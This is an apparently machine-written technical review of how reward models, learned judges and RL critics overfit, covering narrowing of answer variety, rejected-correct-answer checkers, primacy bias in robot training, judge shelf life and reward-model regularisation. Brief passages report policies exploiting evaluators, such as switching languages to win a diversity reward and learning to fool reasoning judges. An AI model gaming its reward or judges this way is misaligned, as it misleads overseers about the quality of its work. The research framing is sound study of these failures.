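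Reusing the model's outputs may have reinforced the habit. Developers often use a model's answers from one stage of training as examples for another, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". A reward can therefore keep affecting models after developers remove it, because the answers it encouraged remain in the training data.

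OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage these mentions.

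The case shows a model learning an unintended preference from its reward, but it doesn't prove that an evaluator overfitted, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward. If the company trained a reward model on a few playful examples that happened to contain goblins, overfitting would be a good explanation. But the reward could also have come from a language-model judge instructed to favour playful language. That judge might have scored creature metaphors highly because they were playful, and not because of an accident in its training data. The mistake would then have been to reward the same kind of playfulness repeatedly without considering how often users would see it.

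### Fewer kinds of answer

A model can also become repetitive without any one of its answers being bad. Li and colleagues measured this with NoveltyBench, which generates several answers to each prompt and counts how many differ in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers before they trained it with GRPO and a reward model, and 2.08 afterwards. Over the same training, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

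The change was hard to detect from the wording, because the answers expressed fewer ideas but still used varied phrases. The proportion of different four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct started with less variety, and fell from 2.95 distinct answers to 2.31. Before any further training, it replied "Amazon" all four times when asked where to look first for a leather wallet.

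Both an oversensitive evaluator and a perfect one could cause this kind of narrowing. Suppose a policy gives one right answer 40 per cent of the time, another right answer 10 per cent and a wrong answer 50 per cent. A perfect evaluator scores them 1, 1 and 0, so the average score is 0.5. Under the simplified training rule from earlier, the push is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, towards the common right answer and 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, towards the rare one. The common answer's lead grows, even though the evaluator gives both the same score.

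When training includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of two equally scored right answers by the same factor. If one answer was four times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards. If the reward model scores one of them higher, the optimal policy shifts towards that answer despite the penalty. Without a penalty, a model can narrow to one answer even when the scores are equal, so narrowing is weak evidence against the evaluator. Narrowing beyond what the penalty should allow, between answers known to be equally good, would be much stronger evidence.

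Results on maths problems suggest that training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even when the scores are reliable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using a program that checked final answers to score its outputs. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 14.3 to 23.4 per cent. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts rose only from 50.2 to 53.4 per cent, and fell slightly on two of the four sets. Training mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach.

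Li and colleagues developed Darling to preserve variety. It multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the others in its group. A trained classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. If one of four answers means the same as another but differs from the other two, its diversity score is two thirds. Darling also drops the division by the standard deviation, and the researchers tested the two changes separately. All the trained models in the table used the same reward model for quality.

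| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO without the division | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the diversity measure | 3.35 | 51.6% |
| Both changes (Darling) | 5.49 | 55.2% |

GRPO had reduced the number of distinct answers by 3.2. Dropping the division recovered 6 per cent of this loss, adding the diversity measure recovered 40 per cent, and making both changes recovered all of it. Magnifying trivial differences therefore explains little of the narrowing by itself, although it seems to have prevented the diversity measure from working fully.

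With Darling, the policy kept its variety while training on the same reward model, so any false preferences in that model didn't make narrowing inevitable. Much of the problem was that ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for offering different answers. The experiment doesn't show how much variety a less oversensitive reward model would have preserved without Darling, because it didn't vary the reward model.

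Models trained with Darling had a better combination of quality and variety than those trained with GRPO across the tested settings for how randomly the models chose their words. On mathematics problems, Darling also raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts to 61.0 per cent.

A diversity measure is also an evaluator that a policy can exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded a policy for unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, it often switched languages in its mathematics solutions or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

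Some narrowing may also come from the annotators whose preferences the evaluator learned. If they tend to choose familiar answers over equally useful unusual ones, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will push the policy towards familiar answers without having overfitted. More labels from the same people would only reinforce this preference. To distinguish this effect from overfitting, researchers would need to check whether new human judgements show the same preference.

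### Correct answers that a checker rejects

A hand-written rule can also draw false distinctions, if it rejects correct answers in a form its author didn't expect. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and writes four fifths of its correct answers as decimals and the rest as fractions, but the checker accepts only fractions. Only 10 per cent of the policy's answers then pass. Bay and Yearick give the chance that a group of G answers produces no update as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the share of answers that pass. For groups of eight, this is 43 per cent with the faulty checker and 0.8 per cent with one that accepts both forms.

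The waste is greater on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of groups produce no update with a fair checker, and 92 per cent produce none with the faulty one. With the faulty checker, few of the policy's successes contribute to training.

The remaining groups can train the policy to prefer fractions over equally correct decimals. When a group of eight contains one accepted answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A correct answer written as a decimal gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. The policy will probably learn to write fractions, and the rejections will then stop, but it will have used part of its training on notation and lost an acceptable way of answering. A checker that rejected correct answers at random would waste just as many groups, but it wouldn't train the policy to prefer either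 form.

Developers could ask a language-model judge to reconsider rejected answers, but the judge is itself a learned evaluator that the policy could exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, with enough training, a weaker policy can learn to fool even judges that reason before giving a verdict.

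## Does an overfitted evaluator make a system slower to adapt later?

An overfitted evaluator can make simulated robots slower to adapt. A robot whose critic learned badly from its first experiences may keep failing at a task long after it has collected the data it needs to improve, although researchers disagree about how much of this comes from overfitting. For language-model judges and reward models, the evidence shows only that the evaluators themselves become less accurate when models, questions or users change.

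### How a critic learns from its own forecasts

A critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. It would be slow to wait for the total, so the critic's training target includes its own forecast for the next situation:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount, often 0.99. Training reduces the square of the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the target and the critic's current forecast.

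Suppose the robot from earlier puts a plate in the dishwasher, gets no reward yet, and the critic values its next move at 0.80. The target for the current move is 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792. If the critic wrongly values the next move at 2, the target becomes 1.98, and training copies the mistake back to the current move. Training also pushes the policy toward actions with high forecasts, so it learns to choose the overrated action. Trying that action can correct the mistake, but only if the critic still learns from the result.

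Sometimes the forecasts grow without limit. Suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is zero, but the critic always values the next action 10 per cent higher than the current one. Each target is then 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089, times the current forecast. After 100 rounds of fitting these targets, the forecasts are about 5,000 times their original size. Common algorithms calculate targets from a delayed copy of the critic and use the lower of two critics' forecasts, which makes such growth less likely but doesn't prevent it.

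Robots collect data slowly, so many algorithms store every step in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The critic therefore trains most often on the earliest steps, which were collected when the policy was at its worst. If the program makes one update per step and each update draws 256 stored steps, a step stored at time t gets drawn about 256 × ln(1,000,000/t) times over a million steps. That is about 1,770 times for the thousandth step and 177 for the 500,000th.

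### Too much training on too little data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when early data dominate. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a policy and two critics, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. One version trained normally. The other collected 100 steps of data and made 100,000 updates on them before continuing as normal. That version had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

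Another failing robot, which had made nine updates per step, had collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from them. The researchers tested the data because a robot that can't run collects poor data, which could also have explained the failure. They gave the stored data to a newly initialised policy and critic, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance.

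This suggested a simple fix, periodically resetting some or all of the networks' layers to random values while keeping the stored data.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer of the critic | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All layers of policy and critics | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last three of seven layers of policy and critics | 569 | 762 |

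Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps. The gains were clear for SPR and DrQ, but the error ranges for SAC overlapped. Resets made little difference on tasks the robot already learned reliably.

Resets helped most in the conditions where overfitting should be worst. When SAC made 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled its performance. They also helped more when the training targets were noisier. A critic's training target can include several real rewards before the critic's own forecast is added, which makes the target less biased but noisier. Resets didn't improve SPR with 3 real rewards in each target, but improved it by up to 40 per cent with 20.

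These experiments don't isolate the critic. SPR has no separate policy network and chooses the action with the highest forecast return, while the main SAC and DrQ tests reset the policy along with the critic. When Nikishin and colleagues reset the two separately in DrQ, resetting the critic mattered slightly more.

### Was it overfitting?

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a simpler task, in which a robot finger spins an object, using 1,000 steps of data and 25,000 to 100,000 early updates. The critic's forecasts grew to extreme values even for steps in its training data, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. The robots could still learn afterwards, but most took longer to start after more early updates, because the critic first had to unlearn these values.

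The researchers think the problem starts when the critic overrates actions the robot has never tried. The critic's inflated forecasts then enter the training targets, and the optimiser's momentum, which carries each adjustment into later ones, pushes them higher. The forecasts grew much less when the researchers kept the policy close to recorded actions, which supports this explanation.

They then normalised the critic's features, which are the list of numbers it computes from its input just before its last layer. They treated this list as a vector and scaled it to a length of 1, so only the last layer could make a forecast large. With this change, the robot started learning immediately, even after 100,000 early updates. On a standard set of tasks, normalisation with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as resets with 32.

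Overfitting may still be part of the problem. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) normalised the critic's features in nearly all of their diagnostic tests, and more updates per step still made performance worse. They trained new policies on data recorded from a successful robot to rule out poor data collection, then shuffled that data to rule out changes in the kind of data over time. Performance still fell as the number of updates rose.

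On the researchers' main task, a swimming robot fish, more updates generally lowered the critic's error on its training data but raised its error on held-out data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. They then tested how well four measurements could identify the best number of updates per step out of 1, 3, 9 and 20. Choosing the number with the lowest held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36 on the fish task, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, while the other three measurements gave 2.22 or worse. Over seven tasks, the advantage was much smaller, with an average rank of 1.61 against 1.70 for the next best measurement.

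They also used held-out error to choose a regulariser while the robot was learning. Their method, AVTD, trains five policies with different regularisers on the same stored data, and usually controls the robot with the policy whose critic has the lowest held-out error. The shared data matter because a policy that makes no progress receives only small rewards, so its critic can have small errors and still be poor. Over 13 tasks, AVTD's average rank among seven methods was 3.15, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser. Choosing by training error instead favoured the policy with no regularisation, which did worse. AVTD needs more computing power, and it chose a poor regulariser on one task.

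Li and colleagues warn that held-out error alone can't prove overfitting, because the critic's targets change as the critic does. A critic with extreme forecasts will also have large errors on held-out data. Together, the two studies suggest that runaway forecasts cause the most dramatic failures, while poor generalisation can hold a policy back even when the forecasts stay under control. Hussing and colleagues also found that, at 32 updates per step, resets still helped after normalisation. Much of this benefit came from resetting the policy, so the critic's forecasts weren't the only thing slowing the robots down.

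### Loss of plasticity

*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training can't improve it as effectively as it would improve a newly initialised network. This differs from overfitting, which is a fault in what the network has already learned rather than in its ability to learn more. A critic could memorise its first 100 steps and still correct itself quickly when given better data. Another could make good forecasts on held-out data but barely adapt when the task changed. The failing robot's networks had lost plasticity by this definition, because new networks learned much faster from the same data.

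In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity during training by giving the critic a small extra task. For each input, they added the sine of a random angle to the critic's current output, then trained the critic to produce the sum.

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

The square of the sine of a random angle averages 0.5, so the loss always starts at about 0.5. If a fixed number of training steps reduces it to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If the same training reduces it only to 0.45, plasticity is 0.1.

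Random errors should average out over a long training run, but they may not if the networks learn mostly from early data. To test whether loss of plasticity makes noise more harmful, the researchers trained SAC on three simulated robots, with random noise added to either the sensor readings or the actions. Periodic resets improved average performance across the three robots at every noise level. The improvement grew with sensor noise but not with action noise.

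Noise also reduced plasticity on the harder tasks. On the four-legged robot, most runs that did no better than random actions had severe plasticity loss. But on the easiest task, noise made critics more plastic on average, and runs with more plastic critics tended to perform slightly worse.

The critic's forecasts grew out of control in the worst case, which was SAC on the four-legged robot with very noisy sensors. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping forecasts stable matters more for SAC in noisy conditions than preventing overfitting to early data. They tested only three tasks, with five runs per setting, and did not directly check whether early noisy samples caused the damage.

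Researchers still don't agree on what causes loss of plasticity. *AltNet* calls the precise cause unknown. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write that many measurements correlate with it but the causal mechanisms remain unclear. They studied Proximal Policy Optimization on tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to move a joint, and found that how random the policy's actions were had a significant effect. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory with two causal mechanisms and a remedy, Sample Weight Decay. It points out that each round of training starts where the last one ended, even though the data and the targets have changed.

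The experiments with resets and early updates are direct evidence of a less adaptable policy, because they measured how well the robots performed. But the robots faced the same task throughout, so the results show only that a policy can stop improving as its data change, which is one part of adaptivity. A policy that gets stuck while learning to run would probably struggle with a new task too, but these experiments didn't test that.

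### How long does a judge stay accurate?

A judge that stays fixed can fall behind as the models it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with difficult mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They divided language models into an older, weaker group, which solved about 25 per cent of the problems per attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which solved about 45 per cent. A judge had to choose between a right and a wrong solution by the same model. It saw each pair in both orders and passed only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

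The researchers trained three language models as judges in three ways: by imitating correct judgements from GPT-4o, by learning to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and by doing both. The table gives the DPO results on problems not in the training data.

| Judge | Solutions tested | No training | Trained on older solutions | Then updated on newer ones | Trained only on newer ones |
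|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 30.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | Newer | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Older | 33.8% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Newer | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

**Newer models.** Every judge trained on older solutions was less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across the three training methods. Untrained judges also did worse on newer solutions, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points for both groups, so most of it may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues instead take the trained judges' drop as evidence that judges don't keep up with better models.

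A fairer test is to compare judges trained on older solutions with judges trained on newer ones, using the same newer solutions to test both. The judges trained on newer solutions did better in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B trained with both methods. Training on older solutions therefore makes a judge less accurate on newer ones than it could be.

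Judges trained on newer solutions scored an average of 1.1 points lower on older solutions than judges trained on the older ones, and they scored higher in three of the nine comparisons. A company that replaces an old judge with a retrained one should therefore lose little accuracy on its older models.

The clearest sign of overfitting was that trained judges were less accurate on new solutions to unfamiliar problems than on new solutions to problems in their training data. Their accuracy was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average. The largest drop was for Mistral-24B, from 81.3 to 71.1 per cent. Untrained judges scored within two points on the two sets, so the unfamiliar problems weren't much harder. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a judge that has memorised it can recognise it in a new solution.

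Most of what the judges learned did carry over to unfamiliar problems, though, since the same Mistral-24B judge scored only 38.0 per cent on them before training. We can't tell from these results whether a judge that fitted the training problems less closely would have done better on new ones.

Instead of training a new judge, developers can update the old one, which is called continual training. Singh and colleagues trained the DPO judges on older solutions for three epochs, then on newer solutions for one more. They write that this nearly eliminated the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three judges. But in their published scores on unfamiliar problems, shown in the table, the updated judges are 3.7 to 4.3 points behind retrained ones on newer solutions. Ministral-8B did not improve with the update.

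The updated judges had more similar accuracy on older and newer solutions. That helps if a company needs to compare an old model with a new one, but it doesn't mean the judges were more accurate. The updated judges had only one epoch on the newer solutions, while the retrained ones had three, so the comparison doesn't show that old training made them harder to teach. To test that, researchers would need to give both kinds of judge the same amount of new training.

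### Judges that learned only one kind of test

Fine-tuning can also make a judge depend on one format or set of instructions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges, fine-tuned from open models, on one another's benchmarks. Each did well on its own benchmark. But Prometheus, which was trained to grade one answer at a time, chose correctly in only 25 per cent of JudgeLM's comparisons, while JudgeLM got 82 per cent. When the researchers had Prometheus grade the two answers separately and compared the grades, it reached 54 per cent. The unfamiliar format therefore caused much of the failure, but not all of it.

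New instructions also tended to have little effect on the judges. Telling Auto-J, another of the four, to focus on factual accuracy or toxicity made almost no difference on four of the five tests. Its accuracy on questions about facts was 58.3 per cent with the specific instructions and 59.6 per cent with its usual ones. On the fifth test, a safety benchmark, the specific instructions raised its accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

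Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these judges into task-specific classifiers. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, to output verdicts directly. It scored 81.3 per cent on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4 per cent for a Vicuna model that wrote its verdicts in words. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

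A small classifier passed some of these tests, so a judge doesn't need a large model's general abilities to pass them. That doesn't prove the large judges had lost those abilities, but their failure to follow instructions is better evidence that they had. Huang and colleagues call the problem overfitting, but it differs from fitting noise, because the judges did well on held-out examples of the task they had learned. They had become specialised, and training on more examples of the same task might make this worse. The four judges were based on Vicuna, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, which are now old, so newer judges may follow instructions better.

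### When users want different answers

A reward model's choice of the best answer also needs to depend on who is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test this with a benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four acceptable answers in different styles and four versions of the request, each written to suit one of the answers. For example, one user needs a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another wants to explain it to teenagers at a community workshop. Each request also comes in three wordings, to check whether the reward model's ranking stays the same.

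The best of 24 reward models preferred the more suitable answer in 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It picked the best of all four answers only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A simple grading method can also fail to distinguish enough between answers. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded each answer separately, it picked the right one only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because it often gave several answers the same grade and the benchmark counts ties as failures.

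These low scores don't prove overfitting. If the training data rarely included the style a user wanted, a reward model could fit that data perfectly without learning to adjust to users' preferences. Language models also wrote the benchmark's requests and answers, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the examples by hand. They didn't ask real users which answers they preferred.

This weakness could affect users even without further training. A chatbot that used best-of-N sampling to choose among four drafts in different styles would pick the wrong style about half the time on tasks like these, even though a suitable draft was available. This would make the system less adaptable without changing the policy.

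The studies by Singh, Huang and Zhou and their colleagues measured only the evaluators. To test whether an outdated evaluator makes a policy slower to adapt, researchers could train one policy against an outdated evaluator and another against a current one, then train both against the current evaluator on new tasks. If the first policy took longer to reach the same true quality, even after allowing for its lower starting point, the outdated evaluator would have caused lasting damage. If it caught up quickly, replacing the evaluator would be enough.

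## Does regularising the evaluator help?

Replacing an outdated evaluator corrects its mistakes after the policy has learned from them. Regularisation is meant to prevent some of those mistakes by using a constraint or penalty to keep the evaluator from fitting its training data too exactly. Developers can regularise a reward model through its labels, internal features or scores, or they can average several reward models. Most of these methods helped in tests, often improving the trained policy more than one would expect from the reward model's benchmark accuracy.

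### Labels that stop short of certainty

When 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B but the dataset holds one vote, for A, ordinary training keeps widening the gap between their scores. A soft label of 0.6 in place of 1 prevents this. For a gap of g, the loss becomes

−0.6 log sigmoid(g) − 0.4 log(1 − sigmoid(g))

Each training step then changes the gap in proportion to the label minus the predicted chance that A wins. The gap widens if this difference is positive and narrows if it is negative.

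| Gap between A and B | Push with a label of 1 | Push with a label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.39 |

Training with a label of 1 keeps widening the gap, though more and more weakly. If the label is 0.6, training stops widening the gap at the correct value of 0.405 and reverses any further growth. For a label of q, the gap settles at ln(q/(1 − q)).

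It is hard to know which pairs should be labelled 0.6. The simplest method, label smoothing, lowers every label by the same amount. Lowering them from 1 to 0.9, for example, caps every gap at 2.2. That is still five times too large for A and B. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal policy would make A about 3.5 billion times as likely as B. A pair on which 99 per cent of people agree should have a gap of 4.6, but smoothing caps it at 2.2 too.

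This may be why smoothing gives inconsistent results. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* trained reward models on 40,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. Smoothing raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 64.5 to 61.1.

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave each pair its own soft label. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders, then averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. They used the sigmoid of this average as the pair's label when training a new reward model, which learned to reproduce the average gap. The table shows three pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

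| Request | What the original label favoured | Average gap | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice | −5.86 | 0.003 |
| Help with a running routine | One clarifying question over another | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal over an address | 9.16 | 0.9999 |

The first label was almost certainly a mistake, and the soft label reverses it. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average gap, meaning that the ten reward models, on average, scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels. To check whether the gap reflected label quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched 95.6 per cent of the originals where the gap was largest, 54.4 per cent where it was near zero and 16.4 per cent where it was most negative.

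With soft labels, accuracy on validation pairs also held steady, while the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then dropped, as usually happens with overfitting. At its peak, the ordinary model did better on the original validation labels than the models trained on corrected labels, but this advantage disappeared on GPT-4's labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to fitting noise. Purely random errors can't help a model predict new labels, though, so this noise must follow patterns, such as tastes that the annotators shared but that GPT-4's labels didn't reflect.

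Using reward models to correct their own training labels risks reinforcing the biases they share. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models tend to overrate long and compliant answers. Ten models with this bias could outvote a correct label on a short answer, and the soft label would then remove one of the few training examples in which a short answer is better.

Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive margin, which pushes for a larger gap where the preference is stronger. The usual loss with a margin is −log sigmoid(g − m), where g is the gap, so a margin m of 1 raises the push at a gap of 0.405 from 0.40 to 0.64. The push still never reaches zero. (The paper's formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid, where it couldn't affect training, so the experiments presumably used the usual version.) As we'd expect, accuracy with the margin alone still declined late in training, though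 by less than without it.

Zhu and colleagues proposed iterative data smoothing for their example with three options. After each update to the reward model, the method moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. The third option appears in only one of the 1,001 comparisons, so its score hardly changes at first and the model still gives it about a 50 per cent chance of winning. If each update moves that comparison's label halfway, the label goes from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, and the infinite gap never develops. Labels for the other thousand comparisons settle near the proportion of times the first option won.

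Smoothing the labels toward the model's predictions works because the model learns slowly about options that rarely appear in the data. But real preference data have few repeated options, and a large network can memorise a single pair after several passes. If that pair is mislabelled, the model's prediction would then match the wrong label, and smoothing would leave the label unchanged.

### Correcting labels with a few clean ones

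In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how unreliable the others are. The method applies to single responses labelled good or bad, such as by users' likes and dislikes, not to preference pairs. For each response, a small network estimates μ, the chance that people would label it bad if it were good, and ν, the chance that they would label it good if it were bad.

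The network can't learn these rates from noisy labels alone. It uses them to convert each noisy label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated true label = (y − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Training then adjusts the rates to make the responses and their estimated labels resemble the trusted set as closely as possible. Optimal transport measures this resemblance as the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. If training matched only the labels, the network could get the overall share of good labels right but assign them to the wrong responses.

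The reward model trains on a corrected loss. If both error rates are 20 per cent, the loss for a response labelled good is

[0.8 × loss(good) − 0.2 × loss(bad)] / 0.6

where loss(good) and loss(bad) are the ordinary losses for each label. Suppose the response really is good. Four times in five it gets this loss, and one time in five it gets the version for a bad label, which swaps the two terms. The average is exactly loss(good), as if there had been no errors.

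But the average is correct only over many labels. With the usual logarithmic loss, the corrected loss for a single good label is 0.69 when the reward model gives the response a 50 per cent chance of being good, −1.5 at 99 per cent and −2.3 at 99.9 per cent. It keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches 100 per cent. So although the correction removes the bias that noise causes, a model flexible enough to fit each label separately can still lower its loss by memorising the labels and becoming certain. Pan and colleagues also stopped training once results on validation data had stopped improving.

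CleanRM was tested on three public datasets in which labels were flipped at rates that varied between responses, with 5 per cent of the training labels kept clean. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means that the model predicts the true labels less accurately than giving every response the average score would.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
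|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with an older corrected loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| SelectiveRM, with no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |

Much of the gain comes from estimating a separate error rate for each response, which supports the view that a uniform adjustment isn't enough. Clean labels seem to matter less than the method's name suggests, because SelectiveRM, which used none, did almost as well as TrainRef. CleanRM had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error.

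The experiments suit CleanRM because every flipped label had a known correct value. When annotators disagree because they want different things, an expert's label is one more opinion, and CleanRM would train the reward model to follow that expert.

### Keeping the features and scores under control

Other methods limit how the reward model can fit the labels, rather than changing the labels themselves. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer, which predicts words, with a new one that produces a single score. The new layer starts with random weights, so early training can distort the hidden states (the lists of numbers the network computes from a text). This distortion may remove useful features of the original language model.

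*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* proposes a method called GRM, which keeps the old output layer beside the new one and trains both:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the model makes the preferred answers more probable. This loss keeps the hidden states useful for generating text, so the reward model is less able to reshape them to fit chance patterns in the preference data. The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

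| Training method | Same dataset, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | Same dataset, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Original features frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| Label smoothing | 71.5% | 72.1% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Margin | 72.0% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| Average or minimum of three reward models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
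| GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 78.7% |

GRM helped much more on the unfamiliar test than on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and it helped more when data were scarce. Freezing the features prevents any distortion of them, but it gave the lowest accuracy in every comparison because the reward model couldn't learn enough about preferences. The text-generation loss doesn't always help either. One variant of GRM, trained on 40,000 pairs, scored 61.7 on RewardBench, below the ordinary model's 64.5. In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter GRM reached 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base model and training data.

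In newer tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, four public reward models, including a GRM, gave equally good answers similar scores less than half the time. This wasn't a controlled test of the method, but GRM's better accuracy on unfamiliar pairs didn't ensure similar scores for equally good answers.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overfitting to the size of the hidden states. A score is the product of three quantities: the length of the output layer's list of weights, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. The first stayed close to 1 throughout training. The reward model therefore widened score gaps largely by making hidden states longer and more unequal, and their lengths varied unpredictably on new kinds of answer. The researchers added a penalty to the loss:

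λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

Suppose a batch has two pairs, with scores of 12 and 10 in one and 3 and 1 in the other. The average score is 6.5, so the penalty is 42.25λ. If both pairs instead had scores of 1 and −1, the gaps and predicted preferences would be the same but the penalty would be zero. Scores of 10 and −10 would also give a penalty of zero, even though the gap would be 20 instead of 2.

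The penalty and soft labels therefore limit different quantities. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to both scores in a pair, so each pair's average score can drift. The penalty holds these averages near zero. Hong and colleagues write that it pushes each score in proportion to that score's own size, but differentiating their formula gives an equal push on every score in the batch, in proportion to the batch average. In their experiments, the method made the lengths of hidden states more consistent, but it doesn't directly stop the evaluator from giving very different scores to two outputs of nearly equal quality.

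The tests covered new prompts, answers from language models absent from the training data, and both together, with ArmoRM's scores treated as true quality. Ordinary reward models struggled badly with unfamiliar answer styles. In one case, rank agreement with ArmoRM (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the answers also came from new models. The penalised models agreed best with ArmoRM in every condition. A loss that pushed scores further apart consistently reduced accuracy. Dividing scores by their size, a stricter constraint, also did worse than ordinary training.

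The results were less impressive with an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
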